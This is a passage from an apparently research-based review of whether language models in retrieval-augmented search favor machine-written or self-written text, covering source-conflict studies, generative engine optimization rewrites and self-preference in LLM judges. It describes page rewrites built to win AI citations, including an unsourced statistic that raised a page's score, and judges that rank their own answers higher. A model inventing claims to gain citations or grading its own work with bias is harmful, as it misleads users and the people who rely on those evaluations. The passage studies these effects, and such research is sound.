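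The same judge did have a strong bias toward rankings produced by language models. On the 2019 queries, human assessors gave a score of 0.892 to the ranking sorted by human grades and 0.747 to the best ranking by a language model. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave them 0.864 and 0.947. So a model can show no preference based on who wrote a passage and still disagree with people about which passages are relevant. The evidence that readers follow relevance is therefore about relevance as a model assesses it.

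### Stated labels and unlabeled style

A different kind of experiment tells the model who wrote each document. Abolghasemi and colleagues (Findings of ACL 2025) took 500 questions from each of the same two datasets and gave GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B a list of retrieved documents, ten in the standard prompt, only one of which contained the answer. Llama 3 paraphrased the documents to make the machine-written versions. In the labeled conditions, each document ended with a note on its author, either true or swapped. The researchers measured how often the models' citations pointed to the document with the answer.

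All three models cited more accurately when the right document was labelled as human-written and the others as machine-written. Swapping the labels changed precision, the share of citations that pointed to the right document, by 5 to 16 percentage points. It changed recall, here the share of questions where the model cited the right document at all, by 7 to 18 points. GPT-4 was generally the least affected, and its precision changed by about 5 to 6 points. The fuller results are in Abolghasemi (2026), *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study.

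The effect persisted when every document had the same real author and only the labels differed. With human-written documents throughout, Llama 3's precision on Natural Questions was 57.4% when the right document was labeled as human-written and 45.7% when it was labeled as machine-written. For GPT-4 the figures were 69.1% and 65.8%. Since the text was identical, the labels must have caused the difference. Replacing the word "Human" with random personal names biased the models in the same direction, but usually less strongly. Answers changed much less than citations did, and not always in the same direction.

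The researchers offer this bias toward human labels as a competing hypothesis for earlier findings that models prefer machine-written content. It doesn't explain Tan and colleagues' result well, because their readers saw no labels. A label's effect presumably depends on what a model has learned to associate with words like "human" and "AI", rather than on the style of the text. A model could cite a page less when it is labeled as AI-written and still favor the same prose without the label. The label test therefore can't show whether readers favor machine-written style, and most of the web carries no such labels.

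Abolghasemi's unlabeled baseline is more relevant to this dispute. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 cited the right document for 68.8% of questions, both when a model had written that document and people had written the others, and when the authorship was reversed. Llama 3 cited it for 69.2% of questions when it was machine-written and 71.0% when it was human-written, and Mistral for 76.6% and 78.4%. None of the three cited the right document more often when it was machine-written. Chen and colleagues' findings would predict the same for paraphrases. This test was easier than resolving a factual conflict, though, because only one document contained the answer and the models mainly had to recognize it.

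Current models show a weak version of the label effect. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon rate the writing of four human-written documents, changing only the filename in the prompt. Compared with neutral and human-labeled filenames, names such as "Document_from_ChatGPT" lowered the average score by 0.09 points out of 10 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 for Gemini, but raised it by 0.12 for Claude. In a second experiment with 90 machine-written texts, all three models scored the AI labels 0.11 to 0.13 points below human names. The effects varied a lot between documents, sometimes changing sign. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) also cites a study in which both people and models placed more trust in identical content when it had a human label. These experiments measured ratings and trust, not the use of retrieved documents, so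 they suggest that labels still matter but don't show how much they would change an answer.

### Newer readers

Chen and colleagues tested two models from 2023 and list the small number of models as one of their limitations. Tan and colleagues used models of the same generation, so the models' age doesn't explain why the two studies disagree, but it does limit how far either set of percentages applies today.

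Some of these results would probably be different with recent models. In most of Chen and colleagues' results, readers followed the true passage more often when they already knew the answer. Recent models know more, so they should be better at rejecting false claims about well-documented subjects. Their extra knowledge would help much less with recent events or a company's private files, which are the main reasons to use retrieval.

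Ross and colleagues ran the closest follow-up on newer models, which they describe as extending Chen and colleagues' result. Their readers were Qwen 3.5 9B, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B. Each answered 2,391 questions from five retrieved Wikipedia pages, at least one of which contained the answer, and the researchers changed only the form of the pages. Replacing the original pages with paraphrases by Llama 3.3 70B changed accuracy from 81.3% to 81.2% for Qwen, from 80.6% to 80.7% for Gemma, from 80.0% to 79.8% for Llama 3.1, and from 73.9% to 74.8% for Mistral Nemo. Mistral Nemo's increase was not significant.

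The researchers also checked whether readers did better with text from their own model family. Neither Llama 3.1 nor Gemma consistently favored pages transformed by the larger model in its family. When one model's transformed pages did work better, they usually worked better for readers from other families too.

These results extend the finding about paraphrases to readers from more recent model families. Unlike in Chen and colleagues' design, all five pages in a prompt went through the same transformation, so a reader never had to choose between a human version and a machine version. This experiment shows that readers can use machine paraphrases about as well as the originals, but it could not detect a preference that appears only when the two compete. The pages also contained no planted false answers, and all four readers were small open models.

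The closest evidence for a frontier model is Druck and Smith's finding that machine authorship alone did not increase GPT-5.2's citations. No one seems to have directly repeated the two-passage test, with true and false versions by both human and machine authors, on the leading models of 2025 and 2026. The most useful version would also compare a false passage tailored to the question with a true human-written one, a condition Chen and colleagues left out, using facts the model could not have learned in training.

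## Which features of a passage decide the reader's choice

GPT-3.5 usually repeated false machine-written passages in *Blinded by Generated Contexts* but usually rejected them in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. The two studies differ in four ways that could affect the result.

| Design choice | Tan and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the machine-written passage | A model wrote it from memory, given only the question | A model paraphrased the human passage |
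| Conflict between the answers | Always, with exactly one answer right | In some pairs, after the researchers swapped in a false answer |
| Human passage | Wikipedia text cut at 100 words | 100 words each on Natural Questions, about 69 on average on MS MARCO |
| How the researchers identified the choice | They matched the answer to the answer from each passage alone | They used the answer when the passages conflicted, and otherwise asked the model |

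How the machine-written passage was produced probably matters most. Readers in Tan and colleagues' experiment chose between an excerpt and a direct answer, while those in Chen and colleagues' main experiments chose between two wordings of the same excerpt.

Cut-off passages can't explain the disagreement by themselves, because Chen and colleagues probably used them too. Every human passage in their Natural Questions set is exactly 100 words long, which suggests that those articles were also split into fixed blocks. But their machine-written passages paraphrase the human ones, so both versions lack whatever came next in the article. In Tan and colleagues' data, only the human passage was incomplete.

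The conflicts also differed in kind. A false answer is probably easier to reject when it was swapped into an existing text than when a model wrote a whole passage around it.

How the researchers identified the model's choice matters more for the pairs in which both passages were true, where Chen and colleagues relied on the model's own statement, than for the conflicting pairs, where both groups went by the answer. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested how reliable such statements are. For each of 200 contested yes-or-no questions, Llama 3.1 70B read a set of documents and named the one whose removal would change its decision most. Naphade then removed each document in turn and measured the change. The model had named the right document on 26% of the questions, compared with about 11% expected from guessing among about nine documents.

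Naming which of two passages a date came from is an easier task, so the statements in Chen and colleagues' experiment were probably more accurate. Random errors would have pulled the results toward 50%, which could hide a mild preference for paraphrases. They are unlikely to have produced GPT-3.5's 86% preference for question-tailored passages, which was also measured from the model's statements. A systematic error could have produced it, for instance if the model tended to name whichever passage looked most like the question.

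### Relevance and signs of credibility

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested individual features of ordinary web pages. GPT-4 wrote contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and the researchers used Google to find pages arguing each side. They took the most relevant part of each page, gave a reader one "yes" passage and one "no" passage, in both orders, and told it to use only the text provided. Each passage was paired with at least five opposing passages, and its win rate is the share of pairings in which the reader's answer agreed with it. The readers were GPT-4, Claude Instant, Llama 2 and two other open models, all from 2023.

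The researchers first looked for features that correlated with a high win rate. Readability and the number of different words did not. Lower perplexity correlated with a slightly higher win rate for Llama 2, but this effect varied from model to model. Similarity between passage and question, as scored by a retrieval model, strongly predicted the win rate for every reader except GPT-4. That exception is a reason for caution, since GPT-4 was the most capable of the five readers.

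The researchers then used Claude Instant to edit the "yes" passages in various ways, and compared each edit with a control that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references, adding information, and rewriting the text in a more objective or technical style all left the win rate about the same or lowered it. Opening the passage with "The following text is about the question:" and then the question raised the win rate substantially. So did adding one sentence that made the passage's position obvious.

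These edits also provide some evidence about authorship, although Wan and colleagues didn't design them for that. The objective and technical rewrites are machine-written versions of whole web passages, and they did no better than the control. This is evidence against a strong general preference for machine prose, though a neutral rewrite may also weaken a passage's argument and so hide a small preference. The question prefix helped even though it left the original writing intact.

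"Relevance" covers more than one thing in this experiment. The prefix only labels the passage, while the added sentence states a conclusion the reader can copy. A question-tailored passage does both by repeating the question's wording and answering it in the same sentence. The experiment can't show whether relevance outweighs truth, because the questions were contested and the researchers marked neither side as correct.

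Wan and colleagues also had models rate single passages from 1 to 5 for how convincing they were, and these ratings had little connection to the win rates. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that Llama 2 rated its own passages higher than human ones but leaned toward the human ones when it answered. A model's ratings are therefore a poor guide to which passages it will use.

Results about "fluency" also depend on how researchers measure it. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) reports that human annotators disagreed so much about features of this kind that the researchers turned to automatic measures. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) measures fluency by both perplexity and a readability formula based on sentence length and syllable count. In Wan and colleagues' data, perplexity was slightly related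 to the win rate, while a readability formula was unrelated to it.

### Rewriting pages to win more of the answer

Research on generative engine optimization tests ways to rewrite web pages so that AI search tools cite them. Most of these tests keep the set of retrieved pages fixed, according to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), so a change in the answer comes from the model reading the pages and not from the search.

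Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues introduced the approach in *GEO* (2023). For each of 1,000 test questions, GPT-3.5 read five pages from Google and wrote an answer with citations. A model then rewrote one randomly chosen page, and GPT-3.5 answered again. A page's score is the percentage of the answer's words credited to it by citations, with more weight on sentences near the start. Five equally used pages would score 20 each.

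In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) reran these rewrites with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the reader. They also developed AutoGEO, a method that learns rules from the reader's behavior. For each question, it takes the two pages with the largest difference in score and has a model explain the difference. It then merges thousands of explanations into a short list of rules, and a model rewrites pages to follow them. The table gives the average score of the rewritten page.

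| Rewrite | Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Wu and colleagues, Gemini, same benchmark | Wu and colleagues, Gemini, research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| More keywords from the question | 17.7 | 18.1 | 22.7 |
| Added references | 24.6 | 21.5 | 21.1 |
| Added statistics | 25.2 | 19.9 | 23.6 |
| Added quotations | 27.2 | 23.1 | 24.8 |
| Better fluency | 24.7 | 23.7 | 27.8 |
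| AutoGEO rules | not tested | 34.9 | 43.8 |

The fluency row is the most useful one for the dispute over authorship, because a fluency rewrite is in effect a machine paraphrase, and here it competes with four unmodified pages. Wu and colleagues took their pages from a 2022 web crawl, so people had written nearly all the competing text. The rewrite raised the page's score by 22% to 38%, which counts against the view that style doesn't matter.

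However, the rewrite may have changed more than style, since a model asked to make a whole web page more fluent may also condense it or put the main point first. The gain also depends on whether the competing pages are rewritten too. When Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote all five pages for fluency, no page's score changed by more than about 5% on average, whatever its search rank. This fits Ross and colleagues' finding that readers did about equally well when every page in the prompt was a paraphrase.

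Adding statistics and quotations changes the content, and some of the additions look doubtful. In one example, the rewriting model added an unsourced claim of "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade" to a sentence about robots and work, and the page's score rose by 65.5%.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, found the same kinds of rewrite much less effective. They measured how much earlier the answer cited a page after the rewrite, using GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku as readers. With GPT-4o mini, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a significant improvement, all in product recommendation. None did with Claude. For ordinary web questions, a fluency rewrite moved a page up 0.03 places in the citation order, while putting the page first in the prompt moved it up 0.87.

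Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the measure, arguing that a page's word count in the answer doesn't show whether the model prefers it. They add that the position-weighted scores in *GEO* support their own result. That claim is weak, because the fluency rewrite raised the position-weighted score from 19.3 to 24.7, nearly as much as it raised the plain word count. A simpler reading is that both results hold, since a fluent page may supply more of a long answer without being the first source cited. Neither result shows which of two conflicting dates a reader would repeat.

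AutoGEO's much larger gains come from rewrites that follow the learned rules. A rule to cover the topic comprehensively recurred across subject areas. The rules for research questions also included explaining causes and mechanisms, and those for shopping questions included giving step-by-step guidance. The rules for Gemini, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku overlapped by 79% to 84% on the same set of questions. The rules for shopping and for general questions overlapped by only 35% to 40%, so the type of question affected the rules more than the choice of model did.

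The explanations behind the rules came from a language model and may not describe the real causes, but the rules did raise the rewritten page's score. On research questions, it rose from 20.2 to 43.8 with Gemini, from 19.5 to 35.5 with GPT-4o mini and from 20.2 to 30.5 with Claude. The fluency rewrite scored 27.8, compared with 43.8 for the AutoGEO version. Machine authorship can't explain that difference, because both versions are machine-written. The AutoGEO version most likely scored higher because it covered more of what the question asked for. Tan and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale, as the preference for their generated passages fell when they cut the passages short.

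### One fact in three versions

An invented example shows where the explanations differ. Suppose the question is "When did the Harrow Point lighthouse enter service?" and that no such lighthouse exists, so no model can have learned the date. A local historian might write:

> Work on the tower at Harrow Point dragged on through two bad winters, and the keeper's cottage never got its roof. The lamp finally came on in March 1874, by which time the harbor had mostly silted up.

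A model asked to paraphrase this might write:

> Two harsh winters slowed construction of the tower at Harrow Point, and the keeper's cottage still had no roof. The lamp began operating in March 1874, after the harbor had mostly silted up.

A model given only the question and the answer might write:

> The Harrow Point lighthouse was first lit in March 1874. It then guided ships along the coast, and it remains a symbol of the area's maritime history.

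The three passages are about the same length. The historian's version never uses the word "lighthouse" or the phrase "entered service", so the reader has to connect the tower and the lamp with the question. The paraphrase requires the same step, but the tailored version doesn't. The table shows which passage we would expect a reader to choose if it favors machine authorship itself, and which if it favors fit to the question.

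| Pair of passages | If machine authorship matters | If fit to the question matters |
|---|---|---|
| Historian's and paraphrase | Paraphrase | No preference |
| Historian's and tailored | Tailored | Tailored |
| Paraphrase and tailored | No preference | Tailored |
| Tailored by a model and tailored by a person | The model's | No preference |

Tan and colleagues' experiment most resembles the pairing of the historian's passage with the tailored one. Both explanations predict the same choice for that pairing, so the result can't show which is right. They predict different choices between the historian's passage and the paraphrase, and the nearly even choices in Chen and colleagues' experiment favor fit as the explanation. The fluency results above suggest that wording may still have some effect in longer answers. No study discussed here ran the other two pairings in a two-passage test.

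A reader that follows facts should have no preference in any of these pairs, since every passage gives the correct date. If the tailored passage gave the date as 1847 instead, both explanations in the table predict that the reader would usually answer 1847. The view that facts come first predicts 1874, but only if the reader can tell which date is right. It can't do so here, because it doesn't remember the date and neither passage contradicts itself. A model could rely on memory for the release date of *Bat Out of Hell*. Having no way to tell which answer is right may explain why GPT-3.5 did only slightly better than chance in Chen and colleagues' experiment on questions it couldn't answer unaided.

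### Authorship and the cost of writing

If fit and completeness explain the choice, the reader is responding to text that anyone could write. The historian could write the tailored passage in a minute and add Wan and colleagues' question prefix in less. Machine authorship would then matter only because models produce such text with little effort. A model can write a direct answer to every question in a search log, while a person might do so for only a few common ones.

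Repetition also affects the reader's choice. People can repeat a claim in new words, but language models can do it at almost no cost. Naphade gave four models documents that opposed their initial answers. Several paraphrases of one document changed the answer in 70% to 77% of cases, compared with 63% to 68% for separate documents, although on average it took slightly more paraphrases than separate documents to change an answer.

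In the near future of web search, most pages that restate a popular question and answer it in a short, complete essay seem likely to come from models, because few people will bother to write them. A reader that favors such pages, for whatever reason, would then use machine-written text more than its accuracy justifies and repeat its errors.

Why models prefer machine-written pages would start to matter if people began writing this way too. Puerto and colleagues found that the gains from their two best methods shrank toward zero as more of the competing pages adopted them. If models prefer machine-written pages because they fit the question better, a person who rewrites a page to answer the question directly should catch up, but if machine authorship itself is the cause, the page would still be at a disadvantage.

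## Whether models favor their own writing or machine writing in general

When a model picks a machine-written page over a human-written one, it may be favoring its own writing or machine writing in general. If models favor only their own text, a page drafted by ChatGPT has an advantage in ChatGPT's answers but not in Claude's or Gemini's. If they favor machine writing in general, that page has an advantage with every model, and people who write without AI are at a disadvantage with all of them. In Tan and colleagues' study, models preferred false passages by other models as well as their own, which suggests a general preference, but those passages also fit the question better than the human-written ones did.

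### Two descriptions of the same item

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) had models choose between two descriptions of the same item, with no question to answer. The study collected human-written advertisements for 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B each wrote their own description of every item. Each model then chose between the human text and a machine text, in both orders and without author labels. The prompts resembled requests people make of an assistant, such as recommending one paper for a literature review.

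The overlap between the two texts varied by type of item. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human advertisement to a plain list of features, and the writing model saw only the title and that list. For papers, the model saw the full text without the abstract. The researchers limited the length of the machine abstracts, which otherwise ran two to three times as long as the human ones. For films, the model saw only the title and year, so it wrote the plot from memory and may have gotten it wrong.

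To check whether the machine texts were better, Laurito and colleagues also asked 13 research assistants to choose between the human and machine texts, with six assistants for each type of item. The assistants judged only the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table gives the share of choices that went to the machine-written text.

| Item and writer | Models choosing | People choosing |
|---|---|---|
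| Products, GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Paper abstracts, GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Paper abstracts, GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

People also chose GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries more than half the time, so part of the models' preference for them may reflect quality. For products, the models chose GPT-4's descriptions 53 percentage points more often than people did, perhaps because the models gave more weight to something like a tidy and complete list of features. The human rates are rough because six people judged each type of item, and Laurito and colleagues call this part of the study preliminary.

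The order of the texts also affected these choices. When comparing GPT-4's texts with human ones, Llama picked the first text in 73% of its product choices, and GPT-4 did so in 73% of its film choices. Running each pair in both orders corrects for this bias but makes real preferences look weaker. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that takes the first text 80% of the time, whoever wrote it, and picks the machine text in 90% of the remaining cases. It would pick the machine text 58% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9), which looks like a mild preference.

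The models were recommending items rather than answering questions, so these choices had no factually correct answer. The experiment is therefore closer to Chen and colleagues' quality prompt, which brought out a preference for machine text, than to their suitability prompt, which mostly didn't for GPT-3.5.

### Separating the two preferences

An early workshop version of the study, *AIs Favoring AIs*, had the subtitle "Large Language Models Favor Their Own Generated Content". The published subtitle rightly drops "their own", because a model can choose its own text often without favoring it over other machine text. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, so the fact that GPT-4 often chose its own descriptions may only mean that models in general prefer them.

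*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* uses the same data to look for an extra preference for a model's own text. For each type of item, its author, Dmitrij Żatuchin, arranged the results in a five-by-five grid, with a row for each writing model and a column for each choosing model, and fitted the equation

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i = j] + e_{ij}.$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the share of choices in which model $j$ picked model $i$'s text over the human one, and $\mu$ is the overall average. The term $a_i$ measures how attractive model $i$'s text is to all the models, $b_j$ measures how strongly model $j$ leans toward machine text in general, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. The bracket equals 1 when a model is judging its own text and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ is the own-model premium, the extra share a model gives its own writing. In a complete grid, $\gamma$ equals the average of the five own-text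 cells minus the average of the other twenty.

| Item | Own text | Other models' text | Own-model premium | Chance of a premium this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 0.788 | 0.775 | +0.013 | 0.24 |
| Paper abstracts | 0.605 | 0.615 | −0.010 | 0.74 |
| Films | 0.674 | 0.620 | +0.054 | 0.07 |
| All three combined | | | +0.019 | 0.14 |

The last column comes from a permutation test. If models don't treat their own text specially, it shouldn't matter which column is labeled GPT-4 and which Llama. The test recalculates the premium for each of the 120 ways to assign the five labels. On products, 29 of the 120 gave a premium at least as large as the real one, for a p-value of 0.24. None of the premiums is statistically significant. A model also chose its own text more often than the other models chose that text in only 4 of 15 comparisons, when chance alone would give 3.

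The combined test did not detect an extra preference among models for their own writing. In Żatuchin's simulations, the test had a 97% chance of detecting an extra preference of five percentage points, but it would often miss one of three points or less. Models and people differed by 41 to 59 points in their preference for GPT-4's product descriptions, so any extra preference models have for their own product descriptions is probably much smaller than the preference they share.

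The film result is less clear. The test on films alone had only a 42% chance of detecting a five-point premium, about the size measured. Films were also the only items that the models described from memory, so a model that chose its own summary may have been choosing the plot it remembered. But the film data were noisy, and in repeated runs GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's summaries between 54% and 70% of the time. This instability explains why a standard regression that treats every choice as independent finds a highly significant own-model effect in the same data, almost all of it from films.

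The order in which the options appeared could in principle have hidden a preference. In the raw counts, Llama chose its own product descriptions about 20 points less often than other models'. When Żatuchin dropped the items that order had decided, the difference became 2 points in favor of its own. Mixtral's apparent 12-point preference for its own descriptions also disappeared. Only four suitable rows of the grids had position data, and across these, models on average chose their own text slightly less often than other models' text, both before and after the correction.

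Żatuchin declares a competing interest: he runs Rankfor.AI, which measures how AI systems describe brands. Whether models share a taste or have separate ones would affect its business. The underlying counts are public, and the grids rebuilt from them match all 75 published values. The more serious limit is that all five models date from 2024 or earlier. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from the same company, so the data can't show whether models favor text by their close relatives. The paper cites an experiment on this, *Who Judges Matters* (2026), in which models never judged their own output but favored answers from their own model family by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

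### When a system retrieves its own answers

Much newer models did strongly prefer pages based on their own answers in *RAG Collapse*, the August 2026 paper by Druck and Smith. The paper examined what happens when people publish an AI system's answers as articles and the system later retrieves them. Druck and Smith too have a commercial interest in the subject, because they work for Graphite, a search-marketing firm with a tool for tracking prompts.

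Each simulation started with a question and the pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for it in January 2026. A model answered the question ten times from those pages. Druck and Smith then removed the citations from an answer and had the same model expand it into an online article without changing its substance. They call the result a self-authored reference. In the next round, the model answered from a set that included such articles. The three simulations differ in how the articles enter the set:

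- In Replace All, ten new articles replace the whole set after every round, for ten rounds.
- In Replace One, a single article replaces one original page per round, for 20 rounds. By round 10, no original pages remain.
- In Search, one new article per round joins a pool that keeps all the original pages. A search tool then picks the ten most relevant excerpts, for up to 30 rounds.

Some questions asked for a comparison of named things, such as the best Twitch streamers. Druck and Smith counted these as collapsed when all ten answers in a round listed the same names. They counted open questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, as collapsed when GPT-5.2 judged every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases. The table gives the share of questions that had collapsed in the first round and at the end.

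| Simulation and model | Comparison questions, start → end | Open questions, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Replace All, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| Replace One, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| Search, GPT-5.2 Chat | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |
| Replace One, Gemini 3 Pro | 3% → 80% | 7% → 69% |
| Replace One, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% → 92% | 11% → 98% |
| Search, GPT-5.2 (larger run) | 7% → 74% | 8% → 83% |

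GPT-5.2 Chat is the version that ChatGPT used at the time. Of 1,528 runs, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. About 8% met the definition in the first round, before the model had seen any of its own articles. Only GPT-5.2 went through all three simulations, so the evidence that other companies' models behave this way comes from Replace One, where the original pages eventually disappear. When Druck and Smith ran the process without adding articles the model had written, the answers did not collapse.

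For the Twitch question, GPT-5.2's first ten answers all included Kai Cenat, half included xQc, and two included Squeezie. After five rounds of Replace One, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. xQc appeared in all ten, and Ninja, whom the model had often named at first, appeared in none. Nine separate runs of the same question ended with different sets of streamers, so the model seems to have amplified whichever of its answers happened to become an article.

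Answers can collapse even if the model treats all its sources alike. In Replace All, every page the model reads after the first round restates one of its previous answers, so a name that drops out by chance can return only from the model's memory. The speed at which answers narrowed in Replace One is better evidence that the model prefers its own writing. After a single self-authored article had entered the set, making up 10% to 20% of it, 22.8% of comparison questions had collapsed, compared with 28.7% when every page was replaced.

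In the second round of Replace One, self-authored articles had a citation rate of 38.9% on comparison questions, compared with 9.4% for original pages that an AI detector classified as machine-written and 7.4% for those it classified as human-written. This pattern differs from the one in the product experiment. GPT-5.2 showed little preference for other machine-written pages, although some of the detector's labels are wrong and some of those pages may have been GPT-5.2's own work.

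### Controlling for page quality

The self-authored articles might simply be better sources. To test this, Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 rate every page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. They chose GPT-5.2 because they wanted ratings from the model that decides whether to cite a page. The self-authored articles scored higher by 1.23 points for answering directly, 0.78 for relevance, 0.74 for thoroughness and 0.65 for organization. The two groups scored the same on accuracy.

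Druck and Smith then compared only the pages with top marks for directness, relevance and organization. Among these 193 pages, self-authored articles had a citation rate of 38.2%, compared with 13.3% for the originals. In a regression that included all eight ratings, self-authorship still added about 26 percentage points to a page's citation rate, while being machine-written added nothing.

That is a large effect, but the controls leave out an important advantage. The model had written its first answers from all the original pages together, so an article based on one of those answers combines material from the pages it competes with and is organized around the question. An original page might support two or three names in a list of streamers, while the article supports all of them. The comparison of top-rated pages did not match them on thoroughness. The regression included thoroughness,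 but rating a page on its own on a five-point scale only crudely measures how much of a particular answer it covers.

Druck and Smith's side experiments support this explanation. Cutting pages into smaller excerpts reduced collapse in the Search simulation, which they take as a sign that the articles are influential because they give a direct and complete answer.

### Style or agreement

An article that a model wrote itself has both the model's style and its conclusions. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they can't tell which of the two makes the model cite it more. The same uncertainty applies to the models Tan and colleagues tested, because the passages those models wrote repeated what they had memorized.

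If style matters, GPT-5.2 should over-cite an article it wrote to defend an answer it would not give. If agreement with its own answer matters, it should over-cite an article that Claude or a person wrote in support of that answer. Druck and Smith list very similar tests as future work. Testing a human-written digest of the same original pages would also show whether the advantage comes from coverage.

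The product experiment avoids most of this problem because a model has no prior answer about how to describe a particular kettle, and all the machine descriptions came from the same list of features. Models showed no clear preference for their own descriptions over those of other models. That makes agreement or coverage the more likely cause of the large effect in *RAG Collapse*, although the models and tasks also differed.

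By contrast, *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that models preferred résumés they had generated themselves to those written by humans or other models, even when the quality of the content was controlled. It put the bias against human-written résumés at 68% to 88%. Agreement with the content is an unlikely explanation, because a model shouldn't have its own opinion about an applicant's career. Style or presentation is more likely. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reports that the own-model bias in this study varied a lot between models, which may be why an average over five older models showed so little.

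### Evidence from models used as judges

Researchers have studied self-preference most closely in models that grade other models' answers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) established the subject. It defined self-preference as a model scoring its own outputs above others' when human annotators consider them equally good. It studied summaries by three models and linked the preference to a model's ability to recognize its own text, which made self-preference look like a kind of self-awareness. Later papers that find models favor their own work, including *RAG Collapse*, usually cite this paper.

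Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) showed in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that guessing can explain much of the evidence that models prefer their own writing. When a judge had answered a math problem wrongly and then had to choose between its own answer and a correct one, earlier studies counted a vote for its own answer as self-preference. But a judge that can't solve the problem may be guessing, and an unbiased guesser would pick its own answer half the time. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the test with another model's wrong answer to the same problem in place of the judge's own. They measured self-preference as the difference between how often the judge chose its own wrong answer and how often it chose the other model's.

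They reran four earlier studies this way, with 16 models and 37,448 evaluation pairs. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured. On the summarization task from Panickssery and colleagues, the effect reversed. GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries 47% to 49% of the time and for other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often. This result depends on GPT-5's judgment of which summaries were inferior.

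The average obscures substantial bias in some models, mostly larger ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 23 points more often than for other models' wrong answers, though this is based on only 58 questions. The overall results were about the same, but less precise, when Roytburg and colleagues used only rival responses that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Agreement on the final answer therefore doesn't explain the remaining bias, though the judge may still have found its own reasoning more convincing.

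Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models and found that some favored their own answers and others disfavored them. Each model answered 100 general questions, and two outside models scored the answers. Each model then chose between its own answer and one with nearly the same score. The researchers counted a pair only when the model picked its own answer whichever of the two was shown first, and subtracted how often it picked one given answer over another when neither was its own.

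Of 20 models, eight favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Seven models did poorly at picking the better answer even when the difference in quality was large, so their results mean little. The other 13 were still split, with six clearly favoring themselves, four clearly favoring others and three near neutral. The equal scores also depend on the accuracy of the two scoring models, whose scores had a correlation of 0.66.

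The newest evidence points more firmly toward self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model wrote them. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. This cancels out differences in quality, because every judge ranks the same text. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average.

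That figure slightly overstates the bias. When a judge moves its own answer up by $b$ places, the other seven fall by $b/7$ on average, so if all judges do this, the measured gap is $8b/7$. A gap of 1.22 places then corresponds to a shift of about 1.07, which is still large in a list of eight.

These rankings are ambiguous in the same way as the citations in *RAG Collapse*. Clinical answers take positions on diagnosis or treatment, and a model that would prescribe a certain drug will tend to rate an answer prescribing it as accurate. Ansari and colleagues found that the preference persisted without a scoring guide and weakened slightly, by 0.09 places, when the judges could see which model had written each answer. Neither test separates a preference for a model's style from agreement with its medical opinions.

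According to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found in 2024 that model judges give higher scores to low-perplexity text, meaning text that is predictable to them, regardless of who wrote it. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so self-preference could be a side effect of preferring familiar wording. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared only outputs that were highly predictable to the judge and still found some self-preference. On a measure where 1 means no bias, the judges scored 1.48 on a coding benchmark but only 1.03 on a medical one.

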